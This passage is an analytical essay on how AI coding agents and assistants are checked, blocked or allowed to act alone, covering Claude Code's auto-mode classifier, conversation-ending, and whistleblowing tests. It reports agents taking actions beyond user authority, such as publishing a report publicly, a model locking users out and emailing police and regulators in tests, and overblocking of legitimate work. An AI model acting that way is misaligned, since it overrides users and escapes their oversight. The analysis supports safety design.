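An overeager action is an agent's attempt to help that goes further than the user authorised. The classifier meant to catch these actions was tested on only 52 cases, so its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

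A separate stress test gave much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises 128 scenarios that varied how clear the instruction was, how much the action could affect and how risky the setting was. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that went beyond the user's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (20%). The scenarios were designed to be difficult, so error rates should be lower in ordinary work. But vague instructions are common, and the test suggests auto mode handles them badly.

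Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. These changes helped cut the miss rate from 12% to 7% when Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked the system with artificial cases. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because people choose their own mode and may use auto mode for different work.

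A wrong block usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This limit is sensible because an agent that keeps running into blocks may be misreading the task or trying to get around the classifier.

Most of auto mode's blocks override the agent, and many protect the user from actions they never asked for. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the report on a public site instead. But auto mode can also block what the user wants. It treats sending code or secrets to an outside destination as a hard limit, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

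An update can make an assistant block its users much more often. Vaughan (2026) describes a July update to OpenAI's Codex that stopped developers from sending ordinary changes to their own private repositories. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days.

### Ending a conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer apps. The company described this as a last resort for rare, extreme cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests, after repeated attempts to redirect the user had failed. The models could also end a conversation if the user asked.

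Anthropic introduced the feature mainly because its models might have welfare that matters morally, though it considers this very uncertain. The feature is therefore only partly a protective override in the sense used so far, because the harm it is meant to prevent may be to the model.

When the assistant ends a conversation, the user can't send more messages in it, but they can immediately start another or edit an earlier message and continue from there. The feature is therefore almost useless against a determined attacker, but ending a conversation by mistake does the user fairly little harm.

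Anthropic told the models not to end conversations with people who might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Ending the conversation could cut those users off from help when they most need it. The exception is hard to apply because a person in crisis may also be abusive.

### Contacting third parties

An assistant that contacts the authorities by mistake can do much more damage. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes tests in which the model found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. The testers had given it access to a command line and told it to act boldly or take initiative. The model sometimes locked users out of computer systems or emailed journalists and the police. In one test, it wrote to US regulators to report that a fictional drug company had falsified its clinical trial data.

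The reaction was hostile, particularly after an Anthropic researcher described the behaviour on social media. Critics worried that the assistant would spy on its users. The researcher withdrew the post and explained that the behaviour had appeared in tests that gave the model unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions. The tests show that a model can act this way without anyone asking it to report, but they do not show how often it would do so in ordinary use. The system card warned that the behaviour could misfire if a user gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

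Companies also alert third parties under their own policies. In 2025, OpenAI planned parental controls that would notify parents when its system detects that a teenager is in acute distress. Beebom reports that in rare cases the company may share essential information with parents or emergency responders. For adults, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a milder step, connecting people with someone they trust.

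OpenAI said in August 2025 that human reviewers examine conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others. The reviewers may inform the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. At the time, the company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

Human review reduces false reports but can lead to missed interventions. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the attacker's account the previous June. It had considered telling the police but decided the activity didn't meet its threshold for reporting.

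### What the companies tell their models

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, says Claude could in principle be right to report severe misconduct without permission after exhausting other options. For now, however, it tells Claude to basically rule this out. It says Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, mistakes could be serious, and society has no arrangements for dealing with reports from an AI.

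Claude may object, propose an alternative, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part. It may also report a concern through a designated channel if someone with the appropriate authority has approved this. The constitution advises particular caution before destructive actions, when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, reaches a similar position in a different way. Since September 2025, it has prohibited models from pursuing goals beyond those their instructions imply, including the goal of enforcing laws or morality, for example by whistleblowing. It also tells agents to limit side effects, prefer reversible actions, and check with the user when in doubt.

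Anthropic treats the ban as provisional because its main reason for it would weaken if models became much better at judging evidence. OpenAI bases the ban on the assistant's role, a reason that such an improvement would not weaken.

### Whether an assistant should act alone

The argument for acting alone is that refusing to help may not prevent harm. If a company is faking drug trials, patients may die, and an agent that reads all the files may be the first to notice. Its refusal doesn't protect the patients if an employee can finish the work by hand. Many people would expect a human assistant in that position to tell someone.

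A human assistant can usually find out more than an AI agent can before accusing anybody. The agent may have only a folder of documents, and invented test data can look very much like fraud. The agent often can't phone a colleague, check who wrote a file or wait a week to see what happens.

Other people can exploit an AI agent's willingness to report wrongdoing. Someone who wanted to harm a competitor could send it forged documents, knowing that the competitor's AI agent would read them and might alert a regulator. An agent that reports more readily is more useful for this kind of attack.

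Reports would also have the same base-rate problem as refusals. Suppose an assistant handles 100 million conversations a week, ten of which reveal a grave crime. If it reports nine of those ten and one in every million of the rest, about 100 of its 109 weekly reports will be false. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistake, so a single misunderstanding could lead them to accuse many companies at once.

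A business that fears false reports may keep its documents away from the assistant, or use one with weaker safeguards. The business then loses the milder protections as well.

For now, the case against unilateral reporting seems stronger, mainly because the milder options are much easier to reverse. An agent can stop work, tell the user why and leave the files intact, but some serious wrongdoing will continue. A channel to a compliance officer or an outside auditor would reduce this problem, because a person could check the evidence before anyone acted on it. It wouldn't help if that person were part of the fraud.

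### A worked case: deleting a production database

Suppose an engineer tells an agent, "Delete the old customer database." The agent finds a database with a matching name, but the company's live service depends on it. The engineer may have confused two names, or may be retiring the service.

The system should decide whether to intervene based on the command's effect, because a rule triggered by the word "delete" would often interrupt harmless work. Before a deletion, it should check whether the database is in production, whether anyone has used it recently and whether a backup exists. A deletion, unlike a conversation about a dangerous subject, has an identifiable last point at which the system can intervene, so it can run these checks just before the deletion, after the agent has finished the safe preparation.

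A classifier that looks for the user's consent may not be enough, because the engineer did ask for a deletion. The business should add an explicit rule for production databases. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, Claude Code's rules for blocking an action or requiring a confirmation prompt run before the classifier, so a mistaken reading of consent can't bypass them.

The least forceful action that works is to pause. The agent has no reason to end the session, restrict the engineer's account or alert anyone outside the company. It could also offer to take the database offline and keep a copy for seven days before deleting it.

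A seven-day delay before deletion may protect the company better than a prompt would. As an invented example, suppose engineers order ten database deletions by mistake each year. A prompt that worked as well as those in Anthropic's experiment would stop one or two. If people noticed nine of the mistakes within seven days, the delay would let the company recover nine databases. A business with a legal duty to erase data quickly might need a shorter delay.

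The notice should contain the facts that would change the engineer's mind. For example, "This database received 4,000 orders today and has no backup" is much harder to ignore than "Are you sure?", which is easy to approve without reading. Because such notices would be rare, engineers would be less likely to get into the habit of approving them.

The engineer also needs a way to override the pause, because some production databases should be deleted. Typing the database's full name is more deliberate than pressing a key, and it would catch a mix-up between two names. It doesn't prove that the engineer has authority, so the system should check their permissions separately and might require a second person's approval for the most important databases. The agent must not be able to approve its own request or avoid the pause by running the same command from a script.

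If the check fails, the system should leave the database alone. For agents that take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI similarly advises pausing high-risk changes for human approval, keeping audit logs and blocking the action when review is unavailable. Unlike Auto GCAS, the system can usually wait safely, because the data will still be there in an hour. An exception would be a database that is leaking customers' details. The agent could then propose cutting off outside access, which stops the leak and is easy to undo.

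The record should include the instruction, the exact command, the facts the system checked, the notice it showed and the name of whoever approved or cancelled the deletion. It should be stored where the agent can't edit it. Reviewers can then count the unnecessary pauses, and investigate if engineers start approving nearly every paused deletion within a second or two.

An engineer who thinks the rule is wrong should be able to appeal to a person with the power to change it, and quickly if the block is prolonging an outage. One disputed deletion shouldn't restrict the engineer's other work. Account-level flags caused this problem for some Codex users. If the appeal succeeds, the business should allow the deletion and correct the rule so that it doesn't block the next engineer.
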